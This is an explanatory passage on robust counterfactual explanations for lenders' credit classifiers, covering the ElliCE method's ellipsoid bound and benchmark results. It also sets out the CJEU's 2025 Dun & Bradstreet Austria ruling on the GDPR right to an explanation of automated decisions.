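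Lenders regularly retrain their classifiers, so advice can stop working while someone is following it. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) look for counterfactuals that work for many classifiers at once. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains all models whose training error, including any penalty on large weights, is within a small ε of the best model's. These models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about a particular applicant.

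ElliCE approximates this set with an ellipsoid around the best model. For a linear classifier, a counterfactual x works for every model in the ellipsoid if

θᵀx − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t

The first term is the best model's score for x, and t is the score needed for approval. The matrix H describes how quickly the training error grows as the model's weights change. The square root is the largest drop in the score under any model in the ellipsoid. If ε is 0.02 and xᵀH⁻¹x is 4, the square root is √0.16 = 0.4, so a record that scores 0.3 above t could be rejected by another model in the ellipsoid, while one that scores 0.5 above t would be approved by all of them.

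The table shows results for neural networks on the FICO credit data. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals that worked for every alternative model in the test, followed by their average distance from the original record.

| Method | Retrained models | Random noise in the weights | Adversarial changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliCE | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 4.91 | 100%, 5.06 |
| Delta-robustness | 100%, 4.00 | 100%, 5.67 | 96%, 5.70 |
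| T:Rex | 83%, 3.12 | 1%, 3.07 | 0%, 2.77 |

T:Rex's counterfactuals required the smallest changes, but almost none survived the two harder tests. ElliCE's counterfactuals were 13% farther away than T:Rex's in the first test and 83% farther in the third. ElliCE took about 1.8 seconds, compared with 242 for Delta-robustness. ElliCE's advantage was smaller on the German credit data, where all three methods scored at least 97% in every test and Delta-robustness required slightly smaller changes.

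Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, protection against a larger set of models always requires a larger change. The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, and for neural networks it allows only the last layer to vary. The ellipsoid is also defined by a single training dataset, so if a lender retrains on new data after a recession, the new classifier may fall outside it.

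The alternative to a robust counterfactual is for the lender to honor the counterfactual it gave. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the changes gets the loan even if the classifier has changed. The lender then bears the risk of retraining, whereas a robust counterfactual guards against that risk by requiring the applicant to do more. An explanation or audit of a past decision, such as Mary's rejection, needs neither robustness nor a promise, because it concerns the classifier that made the decision.

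### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law gives people a right to information about automated decisions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave CK information that suggested her credit was very good.

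The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU held that this includes a right to an explanation, with the following requirements:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.
- The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A mathematical formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
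- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, however complex the process.
- If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

The judgment leaves the Austrian court to decide whether a counterfactual is enough, and does not require one. It states that the court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

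The judgment also leaves open how many variations a company should describe, which features may vary, and whether the person must be able to make the changes. It does not require the smallest change or advice that will still work later. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it assigned to CK for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, but the CJEU did not adopt this list. For our loan applicant, the intervals would include the five for the risk score.

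The purpose of the right is a reason to include features that people cannot change. According to the CJEU, the information is mainly meant to let people express their views on a decision and contest it. If Mary learned only that a higher weight would have got her the job, she would lack the best ground for contesting her rejection. A company that gave her only this counterfactual would probably also fail to meet the requirement that she can understand which of her data it used.
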